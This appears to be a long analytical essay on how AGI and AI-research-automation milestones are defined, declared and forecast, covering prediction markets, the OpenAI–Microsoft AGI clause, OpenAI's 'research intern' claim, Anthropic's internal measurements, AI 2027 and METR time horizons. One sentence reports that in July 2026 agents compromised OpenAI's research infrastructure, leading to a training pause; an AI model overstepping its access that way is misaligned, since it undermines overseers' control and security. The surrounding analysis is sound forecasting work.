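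Some firms decide for themselves whether AGI has arrived. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the technology advisory firm Forrester, announces that AGI is here according to criteria the firm wrote in August 2025. These require software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building its own tools. Forrester deserves some credit for publishing the criteria beforehand, along with a forecast that the earliest stage would arrive between 2026 and 2030. But the criteria contain no thresholds, so it isn't clear how much learning or collaboration is enough. The same firm also wrote the definition, made the forecast and declared it correct, while selling advice on the subject.

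### An announcement as the event

A question about whether a company will announce AGI can be resolved without an expert panel or a definition of AGI. Metaculus hosted a question on whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. It drew forecasts from 121 people and resolved No.

The betting markets have longer-running versions. Kalshi has one that covers any company, and Solflare, a crypto wallet that offers the same market, gives the rules in *When will any company achieve AGI?* The company must officially and explicitly announce that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" don't count. Before September 2026, traders put the chance of such an announcement at 64% before 2029 and 71% before 2030.

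A second Kalshi market covers OpenAI alone. Under the rules in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the outcome is "verified from OpenAI", so the company traders are betting on also supplies the evidence. In spring 2026 the price was 15% for an announcement before 2027 and 44% before 2030. Polymarket's equivalent was at 12% for an announcement before 2027, with about seven months to go. The Polymarket market relies on a consensus of reporting, and *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, from the rule-comparison site ClearMarket, notes that the rules have no tie-break if sources conflict. Holders of the UMA token would have to settle the dispute.

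These prices look wildly inconsistent with LEAP. The experts' figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039 that most of the panel will agree AGI exists (0.8 × 0.25), while the traders expected some company to announce it before 2030. Yet nobody has to be wrong, because a company can announce AGI long before most experts are convinced. Suppose a trader sees a 30% chance that a system meeting LEAP's definition will exist before 2030. If it does, the trader thinks some company is 90% likely to announce AGI, and if it doesn't, still 60% likely. The chance of an announcement is then

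0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69,

close to the market price. When the announcement comes, the trader should think it only 39% likely to be true (0.27 / 0.69). That is some evidence, since the trader started at 30%, but not much.

The title of the OpenAI market, "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", doesn't show this. The market on any company has a further weakness. As worded, its rule covers any public or private company, so a three-person start-up could resolve the question with a press release that no expert believed.

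The exact wording became important on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and executives said the model could mark the arrival of AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). According to an account of the press briefing quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that no contract depended on the term any longer, and that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

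Brockman's answer should not count under Kalshi's rule, because feeling that one is in the AGI era is different from stating that one has achieved AGI. Polymarket's case is less clear because it relies on a consensus of reporting, and someone who saw only the headlines could easily conclude that OpenAI had announced AGI. The answer shows why Metaculus discourages criteria that depend on somebody's exact words.

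### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a formal declaration of AGI would have been worth a great deal of money. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to commercialise its technology, but those rights were to end once AGI arrived. Like a forecasting site, the two companies therefore needed a definition of AGI and someone to decide whether it had been met. Willison (2026) traces how both changed in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

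| Date | What counted as AGI | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's Charter describes highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI |
| 2023 | Reportedly, systems able to generate the maximum profit owed to early investors, about $100 billion | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | A definition in the contract, not given in the announcement | OpenAI declares, and an independent expert panel verifies |
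| April 2026 | No definition needed, because payments no longer depend on AGI | Nobody |

The Charter's phrase would fail the clairvoyance test because it doesn't specify what counts as "most" work, or whether the systems must already be doing it. The profit test sounds much more exact, but it was a poor proxy for AGI. A company could make $100 billion from a popular chatbot that falls well short of AGI, and price competition could keep profits low for a company that had built AGI. The test also wasn't fully observable, because the reported condition was that the systems had the *ability* to generate the profit, which OpenAI could in principle have met with a persuasive projection.

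TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* describes the original AGI clause as a vague provision that OpenAI alone could trigger. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's announcement didn't name the panel's members or explain how they would be chosen.

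OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service also ran until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products no longer depended on AGI. They ran through 2032 and included any models and products that came after AGI.

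The panel never had a declaration to verify. In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the process were unchanged, and two months later they removed the need for both. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* says that OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft published the same terms, under which its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, which seems right, and Brockman's answer in September confirms it.

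So two companies with ample legal resources and a strong incentive to define AGI well ended up replacing it with a date and a cap on payments. They may have had other commercial motives, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers. But a fixed date has the advantage that nobody can dispute whether it has arrived.

### Reasons to declare and reasons to stay silent

While the clause was in force, OpenAI had an incentive to declare AGI early, because that would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft, while Microsoft would have benefited from denying it. Such opposed interests can help a panel, since each side has a reason to present the best evidence for its case. No opposing parties will present evidence to LEAP's panelists before they vote.

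OpenAI nevertheless didn't use the clause. It may have thought that its models fell short, or that a fight with its largest partner would do more harm than good. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart, which makes a company's silence hard to interpret. When OpenAI released GPT-5 without claiming AGI, the Metaculus question resolved correctly, but the result could reflect the model's limits, the terms of the contract or the company's view of what the public would believe.

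Since April 2026, a declaration of AGI has had no direct effect on what OpenAI owes Microsoft. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term, and that OpenAI therefore has nothing to lose by using it to its advantage. The timing fits this view, since OpenAI began to talk of an AGI era about four months after the clause ended. But GPT-6 Astra was also much stronger than its predecessors, and we can't tell from one launch how much of the change in language was due to the end of the clause and how much to the stronger model.

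Siegler is probably wrong that claiming AGI has no downside. If a company flatly said it had built AGI, people would look for ordinary tasks that its model fails, and governments might pay it unwelcome attention. Saying "Welcome to the AGI era" gets most of the publicity without making a claim that anyone can refute. Well-known companies will therefore tend to prefer phrases like this, which Kalshi's rules exclude, and the market could stay open for years while the industry talks as though AGI had arrived. An obscure company has less reputation to lose and more to gain from a headline, so the announcement that resolves the market may come from a firm with a much weaker system.

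Companies can be more definite about goals they have defined themselves. OpenAI has already declared that it achieved one of its goals, building an AI system that works as a research intern.

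## OpenAI's research intern and its automated researcher due by March 2028

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was planning for AI research interns by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028 (OpenAI, 2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the first "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" and the second a "legitimate AI researcher". Both warned that the dates might be quite wrong.

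When a viewer asked when AGI would happen, Altman replied that the term had become overloaded. He thought it more useful to aim for an automated researcher by a particular month "and define what that means". This is sensible because "AI researcher" is narrower than AGI and a month is easy to check. But OpenAI kept adjusting the definition until it announced the result.

### The wording before and after

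On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal, "according to our measurements". The table compares the definition in that announcement with the company's earlier statements. The March wording comes from Heaven's (2026) interview with Pachocki in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*.

| When | Research intern, due September 2026 | AI researcher, due March 2028 |
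|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Can "meaningfully accelerate our researchers", using a significant amount of computing power | Capable of "autonomously delivering on larger research projects" |
| March 2026 | Takes on a few specific research problems by itself, including tasks that would take a person a few days | Many agents working together on problems too large or complex for people |
| September 2026 | Does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days | Works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment |

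Part of the definition came before the result. Pachocki gave the task length six months ahead, and The Decoder quoted the same phrase while the intern was still due. But the condition about human help became easier to meet. In March the intern was going to work "by itself", and in September it worked under human direction. OpenAI can fairly reply that interns do work under direction, and Pachocki had also told Heaven that people would stay in charge and set the goals.

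The change since October 2025 matters more. OpenAI then said the intern would speed up its researchers, but the 2026 definition describes only what the system can do. A system could meet that definition without saving anyone time, if explaining each task and checking the answer took as long as doing the work. OpenAI's evidence for the original criterion is indirect. The company says its figures are consistent with the impression of many of its staff that agents are meaningfully accelerating research.

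None of the three versions includes a success rate, so "can carry out" might mean completing nine tasks in ten or one in ten. METR avoids this problem in its time horizons by attaching a success rate to each task length.

### Heavy use and finished tasks

Most coverage of the declaration led with the ratio of agent to human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. The ratio had been below one before June.

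This figure measures how long agents run. A researcher who keeps four agents busy for six hours adds 24 hours, or three agent-workdays, whether or not the agents solve the problem. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless reported it as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, distinguished running time from useful research and pointed out that OpenAI counts research support staff as researchers. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, warned against taking 3.1 as the number of extra researchers that AI supplies.

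The spending figures have the same limitation. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents may not account for the whole increase. Researchers now ask their colleagues for less help, which is a better sign that agents are useful. Posts in a main technical support channel fell, and one team stopped holding office hours. But even this shows only that agents are good at troubleshooting, which rarely takes several days.

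The evidence closest to the definition is OpenAI's data on how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. OpenAI sorted tasks by how long they would probably take a person and had an AI classifier judge whether agents did what researchers asked. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The analysis also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which would inflate the success rates if agents' failures tend to be harder to recognise than their successes.

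A task of "a few days" takes a person perhaps 24 working hours, at least three times as long as the tasks in that group. The definition allows for human direction and sets no limit on interventions, so an agent would count whether it needed one correction in three days or one every half hour.

Tejal Patwardhan, who leads research at OpenAI on the later stages of training, said at the company's DevDay developer conference on 29 September that its models complete more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). A three-day task can be treated as three such tasks in a row, each with a one-in-three chance of success. An agent would then finish the whole task unaided 4% of the time if the days are independent (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3), or 33% of the time if success on the first day guarantees success on the others. The true rate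 probably lies between these, and help from a researcher could raise it a great deal.

The declaration is very likely true as worded. Agents can now work unattended for a day or more, and with a person steering them they surely complete some well-defined tasks that would take a researcher three days. But the declaration could be true even if agents fail at most such tasks, and OpenAI didn't publish a success rate for the multi-day tasks in its definition.

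OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's division of AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Very little of the text was high-level planning. The amount of text is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, because it takes one sentence to abandon a project and thousands of lines of code to carry it out. OpenAI gives better evidence when it says plainly that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Nobody expects an intern to choose the laboratory's direction, so this hardly counts against the September claim, but it does show that the company is still far from building an AI researcher that works without a supervisor.

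The technology site Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and announced the result. Forrester did much the same when it announced AGI. OpenAI was more open than Forrester, since it described its methods and conceded that research as a whole would probably not speed up by as much as these numbers, but outsiders can't check the underlying data. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. OpenAI's declaration was also voluntary, though fuller than most.

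### Anthropic's 26%

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* how much of its own AI research and development its model Claude carries out. It did not declare that it had reached any milestone. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

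Anthropic used "led" in a technical sense, based on another scale from Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, through assistance and collaboration to level 5, where AI works with no human involvement. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude could therefore lead a quarter of Anthropic's research in this sense even if a person chose every task.

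The headline number also depends on how much AI involvement Anthropic required for work to count. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous, so the same ratings could have produced a headline of more than 90%, 26% or zero.

To make the estimate, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree of 542 categories and subcategories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the level. The second model may catch careless mistakes, but not a bias they share. For example, if people often correct Claude in conversations that leave no written record, both models would overestimate how much it did alone.

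An outside evaluator could check this with fairly little effort by drawing 300 tasks at random, asking the people who worked on each one what they and Claude had done, and having human raters assign a level without seeing Claude's rating. If the true share is 26%, the estimate from a sample of that size would usually be within five percentage points of it. The evaluator would also need to examine how Anthropic weights the tasks. If Claude mostly leads small jobs, its share of the tasks will be much larger than its share of the hours they would take a person.

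Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations enough access to monitor such figures. An early result is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators saw a good deal of internal evidence and were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions. It added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even people who have seen everything may disagree about what it means.

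Anthropic's figures also show that agents' running time is a poor guide to who leads the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. That ratio is about twice OpenAI's, but it covers a whole company instead of a research organisation, and the two firms may count hours differently. People were still doing more than supervising in about three quarters of the research work. The paper suggests this is partly because employees can't keep up with what the agents produce. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read it all.

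### Three questions about March 2028

OpenAI could declare that it has built an automated researcher the same way it declared the intern, so a forecaster who wants to predict more than that declaration has to write the criteria now. Here are three ways to turn "a legitimate AI researcher by March 2028" into a question. The administrators of the site hosting each question would resolve it.

| | Company declaration | Outside audit | Measured effect |
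|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Will OpenAI declare that it has built an automated AI researcher? | Can OpenAI's best system complete whole research projects by itself? | Has AI made OpenAI's research much faster? |
| Threshold | An explicit statement that it has reached the goal; "close to" and "the era of" don't count | At least 10 of 20 month-long projects, with no human help after the initial brief, each as good as a competent researcher's work according to two of three expert reviewers | Training methods improve at least three times as fast as in 2025, after adjusting for growth in staff and computing power |
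| Deadline | 31 March 2028 | The system exists by 31 March 2028, and the report appears by 30 September 2028 | The year ending 31 March 2028, with a report by 30 September 2028 |
| Source | OpenAI's website, or recorded remarks by its chief executive or chief scientist | A report by an evaluator whose conclusions OpenAI cannot veto | A report by such an evaluator, based on OpenAI's training records |
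| Fallback | If OpenAI renames the goal, a statement that it has met its March 2028 goal counts; otherwise the question resolves NO | If no report appears, the question closes without an outcome | The median estimate of five researchers named in advance; if fewer than four of them answer, the question closes without an outcome |

The declaration question is the easiest to resolve but the least informative about AI. It could wrongly resolve YES because OpenAI can keep changing the definition. The company has already gone from describing a system that delivers projects "autonomously" to one that works "under human supervision", and a slightly better intern might fit a third definition. OpenAI will also feel some pressure to announce the researcher on time, since it announced the intern in the month it had promised. It could remove much of this doubt by publishing a required success rate and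 task length for the 2028 system before it has the results.

A NO could also be misleading. On the weekend of the intern announcement, Kahn reported, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. If they slow down, OpenAI might choose to miss the date, or might build the system without announcing it.

The audit question is the closest to what Pachocki described in 2025. Month-long projects are long enough to distinguish the researcher from the intern, and reviewers can still judge what a person would have achieved in that time. With only 20 projects, though, luck could affect the result. A system that would succeed at 40% of all such projects has a 24% chance of reaching ten, and a system that would succeed at 60% has a 13% chance of falling short. More projects would reduce both errors, but three experts would have to read a month's worth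 of research for each one added.

Whoever writes the briefs does part of the research, because a large part of a scientist's skill is choosing a question that is worth a month's work and can be answered in that time. This was the part of research that OpenAI's agents did least in 2026. An auditor could instead ask the system to propose its own projects, but the reviewers would then have to judge whether the ideas were worth pursuing, and they would probably disagree more often.

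The fallback creates a subtler problem, because OpenAI can decline an audit that it expects to fail. Suppose a forecaster gives the system a 40% chance of being good enough. If it is, OpenAI allows an audit with 80% probability, and if it isn't, with 30%. Assuming that the audit itself is accurate, the chance of YES among the cases where the question gets an outcome is

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 64%.

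The forecaster should post 64% despite believing the probability is 40%, so people who read the forecast on a website will think an automated researcher is more likely than the forecaster does. Resolving the question NO when there is no audit would cause the opposite error, because a firm with an excellent system may refuse access to protect its secrets. Redactions matter less as long as the evaluator can publish the number of successful projects, as METR could publish its main conclusions.

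Of the three, the question about measured effect is closest to people's worry that automated research could make AI progress very fast, but it is also the hardest to write. It must specify a measure of how much training methods improve, such as the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard. It must also define "three times as fast". If better methods cut the computing power needed to a third in 2025, three times the speed means three such cuts in one year, which leaves a twenty-seventh, though a careless resolver might accept a ninth.

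The year 2025 is a reasonable baseline because OpenAI's median researcher still made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026. A threshold of two would probably be too low, because Anthropic may reach it while its agents still need plenty of direction. In July 2026, METR (2026) guessed that Anthropic could reach a factor of two within the next year or so. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

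Substitutes that are easier to measure would mislead. METR explains that counting lines of code overstates progress, because AI may use more lines for the same function and because people have it write low-value code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Asking staff how much faster they work is no better, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

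Research also needs computing power for experiments, so even a perfect measure of how much faster people work wouldn't show how much faster research goes. METR guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses about five times in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain it was then observing, which Redwood considers far too pessimistic. Because expert estimates differ so much, the question has to measure research progress directly.

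This question could resolve NO even if an automated researcher exists, if computing power becomes the bottleneck or new ideas become harder to find. Safety measures could have the same effect. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. A longer pause would lower the year's figure regardless of what OpenAI's AI could do. The question could also resolve YES without an automated researcher, because agents under close human direction might speed up research threefold. METR made a similar point when it said Anthropic's February risk report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

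A forecaster could therefore consistently give a 75% chance to a declaration, 40% to a successful audit if one takes place, and 20% to a threefold speed-up. The 75% would justify a headline saying that OpenAI will probably announce an AI researcher by March 2028, but none of the three forecasts would justify saying that AI will probably be doing OpenAI's research by then.

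## AI 2027 and the superhuman AI researcher

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects AI more capable than OpenAI's planned automated researcher, and expects it sooner. The group became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe OpenBrain, a fictional company that automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. They found claims about the future "often frustratingly vague", so they included many dates and numbers in the story. At the time, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

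### From coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defined four milestones for the AI 2027 scenario. The project has since reworded the two about automating research.

| Milestone | Definition in April 2025 | Wording in 2026 | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding is automated | Superhuman coder: on 5% of its computing power, a company can run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its top coder | Automated coder: a company would sooner "lay off all of their human software engineers" than give up AI for that work | March 2027 |
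| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does the job of the best human AI researcher, "30x faster and with 30x more agents" | A company would sooner "fire all their human researchers" and use only AI ones than have the world's best human team without AI | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median one | – | November 2027 |
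| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best professional at every cognitive task by a similar margin | – | December 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the newer wording for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the wording for research, which it calls a rough version. Between the older wording and these updates, *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) described the SAR as a system that makes "all human researchers obsolete".

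These milestones differ slightly. The 2025 definition requires each AI to be as good as the best human researcher. Under the newest wording, a very large number of slightly worse AI researchers might qualify, because a company could prefer ten thousand good ones to a few hundred brilliant people. Human researchers would be obsolete only if they had nothing useful to add, which is a much harder condition to meet than AI outperforming them in a direct comparison.

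The term "AI researcher" also suggests a narrower system than the SAR would probably be. People who develop AI judge essays, write legal instructions, negotiate for computing power and decide which ideas deserve an expensive experiment, so a system that could replace all of them would probably be good at most office work. The project still has a separate milestone for broader ability, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

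### A comparison nobody can run

The SAR test compares a company that has only AI researchers with one that has only human researchers. Neither exists, because every leading developer uses both. The 2025 model's wording for automated coders is even further from anything observable, since it compares a future AI, placed in the present day, with human coders who have no AI.

A company's behaviour wouldn't show whether it has a SAR either. Suppose its research advances at a pace of 1 with people alone, 1.2 with AI alone and 3 with both. If those people are the best in the world, the company has a SAR, because 1.2 is more than 1. But firing them would cut its pace by 60%, so it would keep them all, and an outsider would see a fully staffed laboratory. Another company might lay off half its researchers to save money long before it had a SAR.

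In principle, somebody could run the experiment by giving an AI system and a human team the same computing budget, forbidding each from using the other, and comparing their results after six months. But the human team would have to consist of the best researchers in the world, who work for rival companies and would have to give up AI for half a year while their competitors kept using it. No company has a reason to fund that, so forecasters rely on proxies.

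### Time horizon

The best known is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

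where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives 50%. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^b has to equal 0.25. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of three hours if b is 1, but only about 70 minutes if b is 0.6. Anyone who quotes a time horizon without the success rate could be out by a factor of ten.

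Kokotajlo pointed out in 2025 that an agent can get better at some tasks and end up with a shorter horizon. For example, if it improves only on short tasks, the fitted curve becomes steeper and may cross 50% at a shorter task length.

Time horizon could rise quickly while a SAR remained far off, because an agent can get better at the tasks used to measure it without getting better at choosing what to research. Software can check the answers to most of these tasks, and companies train their models heavily on such tasks because automatic checking makes the training cheap. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post, argues that this training raised the pace from about 3x to 10x a year, and predicts that the pace will fall again once the training takes up a large share of computing budgets.

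The horizon an automated coder would need is also unclear. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would take a hundred years. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about ten doublings, or nearly three and a half years of progress. His median estimate of the required horizon was three years, which he cut to one year in April 2026 because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone brings the milestone about six months closer. The change was reasonable, but it means that a good result both raised the measured horizon and lowered the required one.

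The shape of the trend matters even more. In the project's model, one parameter controls whether each doubling is easier than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this parameter can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and time horizon is "too poorly defined" to settle the parameter's value.

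### Benchmarks and speed-ups

Ordinary benchmark scores have the same weakness as time horizon, and they also can't exceed 100%. Two forecasters can agree on every future score and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and the start-up Mechanize. Their timelines differ largely because they disagree about how much one can infer from benchmarks about the real milestone.

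Estimates of how much AI speeds up research come closest to the SAR test. Kokotajlo and Lifland define an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is 5 if one week of work with AI improves a company's algorithms as much as five weeks without it. They estimate a multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder and 25 for a SAR. The multiplier also requires a comparison with a company that doesn't exist, but people can guess at it from experience, and a randomised trial can measure parts of it.

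A large speed-up in coding may produce only a small speed-up in research. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding 100 times faster, the project still takes 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505 of the original time, which is a speed-up of just under two. The rest is spent waiting for experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to try next. Staff may also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR's randomised trial with tools from early 2025 found that experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use AI, whereas Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median coding speed-up of two. Both results may be right, because the two groups worked in different settings with different tools. However, METR (2026) has criticised a staff survey at Anthropic for its sample size and framing.

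Despite these problems, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made coding speed-up their preferred proxy in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). They assume that the speed-up minus one has a constant doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. That difference therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, closer to what Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, the date is November 2027. This range is much narrower than the one time horizon gives, but the starting speed-up is a guess.

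### Forecasts that results overtook

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, has forecast two of these proxies. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing, matching the median forecast for 2030.

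However, a reader of the institute's post pointed out that this section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The experts were too cautious, but a question that depends on two or three programming problems is a poor way to measure how far off they were.

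The experts' time-horizon forecast was also cautious. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, so the 3.4 hours they expected by the end of the year implies a doubling time of about seven months. That was METR's old estimate, and newer results had already put the doubling time closer to four months. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos nearly reached the experts' forecast before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the public's median forecast was 3 hours. Experts also gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Even at the old pace, the horizon would have reached eight hours by autumn 2027, so the experts must have expected progress to slow sharply.

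People who work on the measurement have had the same trouble. On 14 January 2026, when the leading model's 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

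The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so there were few failures to show at what task length its success rate fell to half. For many of the longest tasks, METR had also estimated the human time instead of measuring it. Small choices in the analysis began to matter more. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent 50% horizons, lowering them by up to 20%. A 20% change is little more than a month of progress at the recent pace, but it could easily decide a question with a fixed threshold. METR (2026) had already moved to a new version of the task set in January and re-estimated 14 models, so a question writer would also have to specify the version.

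METR then added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Cotra's forecast is hard to score fairly because a horizon on the new tasks can't be directly compared with February's 12 hours.

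Longer horizons are harder to measure. Each month-long task takes up a month of a skilled person's time, and METR needs many such tasks. Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, just when it would be most useful to know whether they were growing steadily or rising sharply.

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff rated new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful evaluation is much closer to a SAR's work than fixing software is. Two kinds of task are too few to establish how far behind models are, but these results show why a system with a very long time horizon might still need a person to tell it what is worth doing.

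### Grading the 2025 predictions

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared their own AI 2027 story with what happened in its first nine months. They calculated a "pace of progress" for each quantitative prediction, where 1 means events kept up with the story and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. Their main result was a pace of about 0.65.

Take SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. The story had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. In its simplest form, the calculation is

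predicted gain = 85 − 72 = 13 points

actual gain = 74.5 − 72 = 2.5 points

pace = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19.

By the end of the year, the best score was 81%. Models had gained nine of the 13 points, about half a year late. A grader who looked only in the summer would have thought progress had nearly stopped.

Other predictions are easier to check by comparing dates. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. AI 2027 predicted that leading companies would reach $500 billion in June, two months later, but OpenAI took six months, reaching it in October. Its valuation therefore grew at 2/6, or about 0.33, of the predicted pace. Revenue exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion.

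The grade for time horizon depends on which prediction is used. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the project's published graph, which contained an error. The project reported both grades. The lower one is the better measure of the forecast readers were given, because in 2025 they could see only the published graph.

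Research speed-up got a low grade for a different reason. AI 2027, published before METR's trial came out, overestimated how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. The AI Futures Project later thought the level at the end of the year was about what AI 2027 had assumed for the start. Suppose the forecast was a rise from 1.3 to 1.5, and the true rise was from 1.1 to 1.3. Measured from the forecast's starting point, the pace is zero, although AI's contribution grew by as much as predicted. In the comments on its post, the AI Futures Project said there had definitely been significant progress and wished for better estimates.

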